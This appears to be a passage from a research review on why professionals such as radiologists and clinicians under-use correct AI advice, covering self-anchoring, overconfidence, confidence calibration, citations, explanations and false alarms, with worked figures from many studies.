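The AI was far more reliable when it contradicted a radiologist's suspicion of cancer than when it raised one, but the radiologists changed their diagnosis about equally often in both cases. They kept 79 diagnoses of cancer that the AI had contradicted, and 16 of these (20%) were correct. A cautious radiologist might defend keeping all 79, since a one-in-five chance of cancer may justify a biopsy.

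Caution cannot also explain why the radiologists kept 65 judgements of "no cancer" after the AI had raised an alarm. Of those patients, 17 (26%) had cancer, and if a 20% risk justifies a diagnosis of cancer, so does a 26% risk. The patients they cleared and the patients they kept calling positive had similar rates of cancer, but received opposite final judgements because the radiologists' first judgements had been opposite. Differences in caution between radiologists do not account for this, since for five of the eight, the cancer rate was higher among the patients they cleared than among those they kept calling positive.

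The evidence is limited because only 23 of the 75 patients had cancer, and the same patients are counted repeatedly, since all eight radiologists read their scans. The radiologists also couldn't have known these rates at the time. Still, one would expect this pattern if they gave their own readings too much weight.

### What feedback and a change of order did

The radiologists did not become more accurate after learning that the AI was more accurate than they were. On the 50 shared patients, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second, and none of the performance measures differed significantly. A summary of overall accuracy may be too general to help. The AI's lead in the first round was about five patients in 75, which a radiologist could attribute to luck, and the summary did not show in which disagreements the AI was right. The radiologists rated the AI's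 accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, so a low opinion of this particular AI may have added to their anchoring on their own first impressions.

They did follow the AI slightly more often in the second round, when their final diagnosis matched its answer in 78.4% of readings, up from 75.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the feedback and to showing the AI's answer first, but they changed both at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The AI was also more accurate on the second set of patients, which could have raised agreement by itself.

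The new order also did not remove the mismatch in how the radiologists treated the AI's answers. In the second round, they diagnosed cancer against the AI's advice in 101 readings, and 15% of those readings were of patients with cancer. They dismissed cancer that the AI had flagged in 72 readings, and 36% of those were of patients with cancer. As in the calorie experiments, people seem to favour their own view even when nobody asks them to record it first.

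In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of whether experts see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, while the other eight made provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's answers. The paper uses "anchoring" to mean the AI's influence on people who see its answer immediately, which is the reverse of anchoring on one's own first impression.

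The eight participants who answered before seeing the AI's answers made 10,560 provisional judgements. They changed 70 of them, which was about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They accepted 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, while those who saw its answers at once accepted 71%. Nearly all of the difference came from non-urgent findings, where the rates were 65% and 76%, compared with 65% and 67% for critical findings. The researchers suggest that participants put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the AI's flags.

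Part of the reluctance to revise may come from the work involved. After finishing 33 judgements on an X-ray, a radiologist has to reopen them to use the AI's answers. In an online experiment on personal finance decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues found evidence that effort matters. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted advice more often when the AI advised on only some questions than when it advised on all of them, and a lower mental burden accounted for the difference. The questions without advice were chosen at random, so better advice cannot explain the result. The experiment did not test whether advising on fewer questions has the same effect on professionals.

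### The price of committing first

Fogliato and colleagues also compared accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They limited this analysis to findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, because the correct answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 experts.

| | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
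| Provisional diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were 2 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right and 4 points more accurate when it was wrong. If those differences are real, answering first produces fewer errors only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right about 94% of findings overall, so showing its answers at once would give higher accuracy, though by less than 2 points. But the differences are small compared with their uncertainty, and the two groups' accuracy across all findings was similar (91% and 90%).

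The order therefore affects the kind of error more than the total number. The face-matching experiment had a similar result, but in the trial of chatbot-assisted diagnosis, seeing the AI first improved some decisions. Hospitals may ask for a first judgement to guard against wrong advice, but this order does not necessarily make every part of the process safer. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

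When several people read the same scan, separate first judgements may also make a majority vote more useful, because seeing the same advice first could make their mistakes more alike. In the first round of the prostate study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses was right for 73.3% of patients, compared with 69.3% for the AI. In the second round, when everyone saw the AI's answer from the start, the vote was right for 75% and the AI for 76%. The two sets of patients differ too much to confirm this effect, and on the 50 patients included in both rounds, neither vote was clearly better than the AI.

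### Anchoring or a justified belief?

Keeping a first judgement is reasonable if it is more likely to be right than the AI's answer. In the first round of the prostate study, the radiologists kept 144 judgements that the AI contradicted, and 64 of them (44%) were right, which is too close to half to show that deferring would have been better. The radiologists also had some sense of when to defer, since the AI was right in 78% of the disagreements in which they switched, compared with 60% of all disagreements. The stronger sign of anchoring is that they treated patients with similar risks differently depending on their own first reading.

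Researchers can also test for anchoring by changing whether experts see the image or the AI's answer first. Experts who weigh the evidence on its merits should reach the same conclusion either way. The veterinary radiologists did not, at least for non-critical findings. However, a difference between the two orders is not enough to tell which one distorts judgement. Experts who answer first may stay too close to their own view, those who see the AI's answer first may stay too close to it, or both may be true.

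A more direct test would show a second radiologist the first one's diagnosis and stated confidence alongside the AI's answer, without saying which came from a person. If the second radiologist gave the human diagnosis less weight than the first had, a likely reason would be that the first favored it because it was their own. The calorie experiments come close to this design, but none of the experiments with radiologists described here used it. The test would still be imperfect, because the first radiologist may know something that a confidence rating leaves out, such as how sharply the edge of a lesion stood out.

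Discounting advice can be a reasonable habit even when it reduces accuracy in an experiment. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well elsewhere, because trusting the wrong adviser can have serious consequences. This caution makes sense when the adviser's quality is unknown. It is harder to defend when a radiologist has good evidence of how often the AI is right in similar disagreements, but the summaries in the prostate study did not provide that evidence.

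## Overconfidence and the discount that comes with expertise

Experts who overrate their own accuracy will discount good advice from an AI even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is, because the right weight for the advice depends on both the expert's errors and the AI's. Self-anchoring differs from overconfidence in that people favour a view simply because it is their own. If overconfidence is the cause, the discount should shrink once people learn how often they are wrong.

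### How overrating oneself lowers the weight

The simple formula for the best weight of advice assumes that the two parties' errors are independent. A more general version allows for overlap, which is likely when a professional and an AI look at the same evidence. If both estimates are unbiased, the weight on the AI that minimises the expected squared error is

(h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

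where h is the typical size of the human's error and a that of the AI's. The correlation r measures how closely the errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. The product r·h·a represents the error they share, which averaging cannot remove. The top of the fraction is therefore the part of the human's squared error that the AI does not share, and the bottom adds the matching part of the AI's.

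Suppose an auditor's valuations typically miss by 10 million and the AI's by 8 million, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The best weight on the AI is 60 / 84, or 0.71, and the combined estimate typically misses by 7.6 million. Now suppose the auditor knows the AI's typical error and the correlation but believes their own typical error is 5 million. They will give the AI a weight of 5 / 49, or 0.10. Their final estimates will typically miss by 9.4 million, so they would do better to copy the AI, which misses by 8 million.

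This mistake changes the weight more when the auditor's and the AI's errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the same misjudgement would lower the AI's weight from 0.61 to 0.28. With a correlation of 0.5, an auditor who believed their typical error was 4 million would give the AI no weight. Few professionals calculate weights like this, but anyone who favours whichever party they consider more accurate can make the same mistake.

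### Baseball fans and a simple rule

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) reports an early experiment on this subject. According to *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball and then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting statistics and his team's place in the standings, and learned that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

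People who did well on the quiz were more confident in their choices, relied less on the rule and got fewer answers right than people who did badly. Both groups had heard the same thing about the rule, so the difference probably came from how they saw themselves. But fans may also have enjoyed picking winners more than applying a rule, and the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence.

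Sieck and Arkes also describe a study by Whitecotton (1996), in which professional financial analysts who were more confident after a few practice forecasts relied less on a decision aid in later forecasts. This too is only a correlation, and the confident analysts may have had good reason for their confidence.

### Trying to reduce overconfidence

Sieck and Arkes therefore tested whether lowering people's confidence would make them use a decision aid more. Participants played a new lawyer who had to predict whether prospective jurors favoured letting terminally ill people end their own lives. The jurors were real respondents to a 1993 US survey, and participants saw their age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. An equation based on the same five facts was right for 77% of the respondents used to build it and 74% of new cases. Participants knew the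 77% figure and heard that accuracy on new cases might be slightly lower. They had to click a button to see a prediction.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then a final 60. Students with access to the equation clicked the button for well under half of the jurors. They were 65% accurate on the final 60, compared with about 61% for students without access, but their average confidence was about 76%.

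When a student and the equation disagreed, the student was right only about a quarter of the time, judging by the published averages. The equation was right in the rest, which is roughly its usual accuracy, so the students showed no ability to spot its mistakes. Asked afterwards how often they had been right in these cases, they guessed 61% on average, or 49% if they had been told the correct answer after each of the first 120 jurors. In many of these cases, they had never looked at the equation's prediction.

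Those correct answers did not reduce students' confidence when they judged the final 60 jurors. In a second experiment, with 148 paid participants, a graph of confidence beside accuracy did not reduce confidence either. Some participants also had to consider, every 40 jurors, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They later looked at the equation for about 44% of jurors, compared with 28% for the others, but were just as overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suggest that they had simply grown used to consulting it.

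The third experiment used more demanding feedback. After 60 jurors, half of the 75 students saw their average confidence and accuracy. They then had to enter both figures from memory and work out how much their confidence should change. The equation became available to everyone only after that.

| | No feedback | Demanding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answer matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
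| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |

Because the feedback concerned only the students themselves, the result is good evidence that correcting people's self-assessment can increase their use of advice. The role of confidence is less certain, since both groups ended up equally confident and overconfidence fell only because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had anticipated this, because students who looked at the equation also saw its stated confidence, which may have raised their own. In a separate check without the equation, average confidence was 71% with the feedback and 75% without it, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test.

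### National security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people recruited online. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability that Tesla would deliver over 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice attributed either to an algorithm or to people, and could revise their answers.

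Lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the usual 0.3 in research on advice. Their forecasts were about as accurate as lay people's when the advice was labeled as human, but less accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice hurt the professionals' accuracy.

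That conclusion rests on three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, but they came two days before the deadline. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the advice averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. A different set of three events might have reversed the ranking of professionals and lay people. The evidence that professionals gave advice less weight is much stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate.

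It is unclear whether overconfidence led the professionals to discount the advice. They were older than the lay people and almost all men, and forecasting was only a moderate part of their work (3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the lay people). They also discounted human advice, so distrust of algorithms cannot be the whole explanation.

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues comes closer to isolating people's confidence in themselves. It asked 403 lay people to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. The two groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own estimates above another participant's. People in the second group still trusted the algorithm more than themselves on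 average, so some who kept their own estimate may have had reasons other than self-confidence.

### Senior and junior clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that measure both clinicians' confidence and their response to AI advice. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts were more confident than the others with or without AI, regardless of how well they did. The table uses the published counts for videos that participants judged both with and without AI. The AI was right in 85% of these judgements.

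| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Right with AI | 74% | 75% |
| Correct advice adopted | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Incorrect advice resisted | 13 of 18 (72%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |

The experts adopted less correct advice but were no better at resisting incorrect advice, as one would expect if they were overconfident. However, with only four experts, the gap in adoption could easily be due to chance. Roser and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups in the direction of changes made when the AI was right, but it depends on just 11 cases in which someone abandoned a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

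A survey found no significant difference in how the two groups experienced the AI, so distrust does not obviously explain the experts' behaviour. When interviewers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, they often could say only that it "did not feel right". Of those surveyed, 88% recommended AI for inexperienced examiners, but only 56% recommended it for experts in Barrett's oesophagus.

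*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between ranks. Three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's answers. The AI gave the right main diagnosis for 95 of the images.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
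|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Share in which they rejected the AI's answer | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| Share in which they had first been right | at most 17% | at most 10% | at most 7% |

The last row follows from the others. The AI was right in 285 of the 300 readings and the professors in 236, a difference of 49. They disagreed on 76 readings, so the professors were right in at most 13 of those.

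The professors had more reason than the residents to reject the AI's answers, but they rejected them about twice as often as their own initial answers had been right. As a result, they ended up less accurate than the senior residents. Junior residents also rejected too many of the AI's answers, so the tendency to reject too many did not rise steadily with rank.

Less skilled clinicians gained most in absolute terms, with junior residents improving by 32 percentage points and professors by 11. This difference is weak evidence about overconfidence, because people who start further behind the AI have more to gain from it. Professors closed 67% of the gap between their own accuracy and the AI's, junior residents 79% and senior residents 96%. In the reanalysis of the chest X-ray experiment, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

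The professors' apparent errors also depend on the judgement of two otologists, who labelled both the images used to train the AI and those used to test the clinicians. A professor whose criteria differed from theirs would be marked wrong, while the AI had learned to match the otologists' labels. Some diagnoses would also have changed over three months without any advice.

Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were far more resistant to correct AI advice than members of the public who classified art by period in an earlier study. The dermatologists adopted correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and resisted incorrect advice in 487 of 569 (86%). This gained them a net 57 right answers, whereas copying the AI would have gained 815. But they also trusted their AI less than the public did, so they may have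 misjudged the AI as well as their own ability.

### Confidence, money and feedback

People are more likely to reject AI advice when they are confident in their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. The odds of adoption fell by 42% with each step up the five-point confidence scale.

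Rejecting advice out of confidence is a problem only if the confidence is misplaced. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people felt surer when they rightly rejected incorrect advice than when they followed incorrect advice or rejected correct advice, so their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. To show that overconfidence causes under-reliance, researchers have to find that people reject advice more often than their accuracy at that level of confidence justifies.

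The effort of weighing advice may also build up. In Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment, people who saw themselves as experts accepted less advice as the session went on, even though the advice was always sound.

Paying for accuracy could make matters worse if people respond by trying harder to use their own judgement. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes another task used by Arkes and colleagues, in which participants predicted which of 20 students had won honours from their grades. A simple formula was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right, while those paid 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right, a difference of less than one student in 20. Camerer and Hogarth report a similar result from Ashton's study of bond ratings, but they caution that many findings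 of harmful incentives need replication. In the chest X-ray experiment, a bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Feedback has a mixed record too. It helped students predicting jurors' opinions when they had to confront the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, but seeing only a summary of their own and the AI's accuracy did not help the radiologists reading prostate scans. The difference in feedback may matter, but nobody has tested the more demanding kind on clinicians.

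### Should experts discount more?

Experts can reply that they give advice less weight because they need it less, and the formula supports this. If an expert's typical error is 6, the AI's is 8 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expert should give the AI's advice a weight of 0.23. A novice whose typical error is 10 should give it 0.71. If a study found exactly these weights, the experts would be discounting the advice heavily, but both groups would be weighting it optimally.

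Overconfidence also reduces a good expert's accuracy very little. If the expert with a typical error of 6 believed that error was 5, they would lower the AI's weight to 0.10, and their final error would rise by only about 1%. Overconfidence raised the auditor's error much more in the earlier example because the AI was more accurate than the auditor.

Some evidence suggests that experts' confidence is deserved. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the most experienced participants were the most accurate and the most confident. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites two studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice and one in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

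Experts may not be more overconfident than other people. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* found them less overconfident in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. But when the experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. Correct advice would help experts most when they are wrong, which is also when they are least likely to take it.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to test the same professionals on two sets of cases. The first, with reliable correct answers, would show each person's typical error, how much it overlaps with the AI's, and how accurate they think they and the AI are. The second would show how much weight they give the AI's advice. If experts give the advice the best weight for their actual errors, their discount is justified. If the weight is too low mainly among those who overrate themselves, including those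 who judge the AI correctly, overconfidence is the better explanation. If well-calibrated experts also give the advice too little weight, self-anchoring becomes more likely. Researchers could then tell a random half of the experts their own accuracy and see whether the weight they give the advice changes.

For yes-or-no diagnoses, it would help to record how often experts at each level of confidence are right when they overrule the AI. Even a well-calibrated expert who is 90% sure will be right in only half of their disagreements with an AI that is equally accurate on those cases and whose errors are independent of theirs.

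## Judging whether the AI is right in a given case

A professional who knows how accurate an AI is overall still can't tell from that whether its answer is right in a given case. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right about 75% of the time. Without other information, the radiologist can only apply a blanket rule, such as always or never deferring to the AI, and either rule gives about 75% accuracy. To do better, the radiologist needs some sign of whether the AI is right in each case.

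To judge whether the AI is right, users look at its stated confidence, cited sources and explanations, and they recall its past false alarms. These signs help only if they correlate with accuracy. A sign that makes all of the AI's answers more convincing leads users to accept more of its incorrect advice as well as more of its correct advice.

### Confidence scores that miss the mark

A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still be useful. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each answer 400 yes-or-no questions about scans, and their mistakes are independent. The AI reports 99% confidence for half of its answers and 90% for the rest, but it is right less often than those scores imply.

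| AI's stated confidence | AI's actual accuracy | Disagreements with the radiologist | AI right in these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 60 | 45 |
| 90% | 60% | 90 | 30 |

A radiologist who believes the AI's score will side with it in every disagreement, because even 90% is higher than their own 75%. They will then be right in 75 of the 150 disagreements. If they later learn that the AI's "90%" answers are wrong four times in ten, they may decide that the score is meaningless and stop looking at it. They would also be right in 75 disagreements if they always rejected the AI's answer, but in 105 if they sided with it only when it reported 99%. The scores are too high, but a user who ignores them loses information about which answers deserve more trust.

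Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's miscalibrated confidence affects its users. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed where photographs of cities came from, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the underconfident one by 6.5 and the overconfident one by 7.2. People rejected correct advice more often when the AI was underconfident, with a disuse rate of 83% compared with 73% for the well-calibrated AI. Fewer than 30% of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the miscalibration.

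In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. They rejected more correct advice from the overconfident AI and did not reject any less from the underconfident one, and the warning did not significantly improve their results. These were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, but a clinician who notices that an AI is overconfident could easily lose trust in its diagnoses too.

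### What a chatbot's wording conveys

Chatbots usually give no confidence score, so users have to judge a chatbot's confidence from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared that judgement with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. The 301 participants were members of the public who read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

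The researchers compared the models' internal confidence with participants' confidence using the AUC, which here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, little better than guessing, so the internal confidence contained information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

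Participants responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subject to find a better answer once they doubted the model's. When they departed from the model's answer on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%. Specialists know more about the subject, so they may gain more from knowing when to doubt the model.

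A model's stated numerical confidence is not a dependable substitute. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. It penalized each model by the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than random guessing with confidence set to the odds of guessing correctly. Even a fairly accurate model can do this if it is overconfident. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% confidence has an average penalty of 0.30, while guessing among four options with 25% confidence has an average penalty of 0.19.

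Models have the same weakness on medical questions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that open models from three families were consistently overconfident when answering questions about medical images, and that larger models were no better. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that models explaining radiology reports rated their confidence at least 8 out of 10 in most of their safety-critical errors (61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok). Accepting every explanation rated 8 or higher would therefore let most of these errors through, although the ratings could still be useful if correct explanations received even higher ones.

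### An AI that sometimes stays silent

A system could also withhold advice when it is unsure, so that users never have to judge its weakest answers. In their personal finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to such a system. The 455 participants were members of the public from Prolific, an online research platform, rather than professionals. The "experts" were the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest.

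One group were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of eight questions. The other group always received advice. On the last two questions, where everyone received advice, self-rated experts accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had been selective and 38.2% if it had not. For other participants, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. By the paper's estimate, a lower mental burden raised the experts' acceptance by about 2 percentage points, which is only a small part of the difference.

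The AI withheld advice at random rather than when its confidence was low, so the experiment shows how people react to an AI presented as selective. It does not show whether withholding advice helps them tell good advice from bad. A system that withheld its least reliable answers would give better advice on average, and users would have better reason to follow it. But it would also give no advice on many of the hard cases, where clinicians most need a second opinion.

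### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Citations seem to offer a more direct check, because the user can read the source. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the AI assistant searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and showed the passages it had used. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

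Their overall rates of adopting correct advice (64.3%) and resisting incorrect advice (64.6%) both varied greatly with how they judged the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Incorrect advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Whether physicians found a supportive citation was a fairly good guide to whether the assistant was right. On questions that three physicians rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found one and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

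However, the physicians seem to have treated a missing or irrelevant citation as a reason to dismiss the answer, when it was only a reason for some doubt. The right-hand column covers 75 cases without a supportive citation in which either the physician or the assistant was right. The assistant was right in 50 of them, twice as often as the physicians, but the physicians switched to its answer in only 19 of the 75. They rejected 33 correct answers in these cases, more than half of the 61 correct answers they rejected in the whole experiment.

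When the assistant was wrong but a citation appeared to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

These comparisons do not prove that citations caused the physicians to switch. The physicians judged whether a citation was supportive, and the researchers did not randomise support. A physician who found the assistant's answer plausible may have been more likely both to call the passage supportive and to change their answer, despite instructions to rate the two separately. The figures on resistance also rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%, and for the higher rate from 79% to 100%. Because no group saw the answers without citations, the experiment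 cannot show whether citations help on balance.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

An explanation could let professionals check the AI's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's output in a study of 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with a short description and a CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

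| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | Correct diagnoses followed | Incorrect diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors, and radiologists did follow incorrect diagnoses much less often with it than with the list of five. But they followed incorrect diagnoses about as often with it as with the bare diagnosis. They followed 94% of correct diagnoses whose reasoning contained errors, compared with 91% of those whose reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they would probably have rejected more of the diagnoses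 with flawed reasoning.

GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format, so that group received better advice. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. But step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases where the output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only. This comparison may miss a real benefit because it leaves out cases where the output was right in only some formats. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the output, so the shares in the table include diagnoses they would have reached without it.

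The *Nature Medicine* study of August 2026 gives only weak evidence in favour of leaving out explanations. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes 153 primary care physicians who each named up to three possible diagnoses for 12 images of skin conditions. All of them saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose by about 26 percentage points with the bare prediction and by about 18 with the written explanation. This difference could easily be chance, as its 95% interval runs from 21 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4 points in favour of the explanation. Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

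These physicians left much of the AI's correct advice unused in every format. The AI was right for about 79% of the images. The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. That improvement is less than a third of what they would have gained by always copying the AI's answer. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first.

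Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient because wrong predictions barely lowered their accuracy, but the physicians got so few answers right to begin with that their accuracy couldn't have fallen much. The lead author offers another explanation in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying that clinicians form their own diagnosis and then test the AI's answer against what they have learned. That habit would protect them from bad explanations, but it could also make them slow to accept good advice.

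Explanations do help in some settings. Annotations reduced under-reliance in the head scan trial. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 82.7% accurate with explanations and 79.9% accurate with the AI's predictions alone. With explanations, 34 of them did better, but 20 did worse.

Some radiologists stop trying to judge the AI's results. Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) studied how radiologists in three hospital departments handled opaque AI results in their daily work. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, radiologists in two of the departments found the mental effort so burdensome that they left the AI's results out of their final judgements. A radiologist who does this will reject a correct answer without having considered whether the AI was right in that case.

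### False alarms and habitual dismissal

Frequent false alarms give users another reason to disengage. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 head scans for bleeding, and 2% show a bleed. It flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without one (its specificity).

| | Scans | AI raises an alert | AI raises no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| No bleed | 980 | 98 | 882 |

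The AI is right on 900 of the 1,000 scans, but only 18 of its 116 alerts, or about 15%, are true. A radiologist who sees mainly the alerts will therefore experience a 90% accurate system as usually wrong. Scaringi and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox".

An alert that contradicts the radiologist is even less likely to be true. Suppose the radiologist finds 18 of the 20 bleeds unaided, raises no false alarms, and makes mistakes independently of the AI's. The AI will flag about 2 bleeds that the radiologist missed, along with 98 scans that the radiologist correctly cleared. Someone who dismisses all of these alerts will be right 98% of the time. But the AI could only have helped to find the two missed bleeds, so a radiologist who dismisses these alerts out of habit loses the whole benefit of using it. If rechecking each scan takes one minute, finding each missed bleed would take a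 little under an hour.

Radiologists who use such a system report much the same experience. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a US network that reads scans remotely. The radiologists used a brain-bleed detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said that the time spent reviewing them outweighed the benefits. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only 2 of the 65 (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

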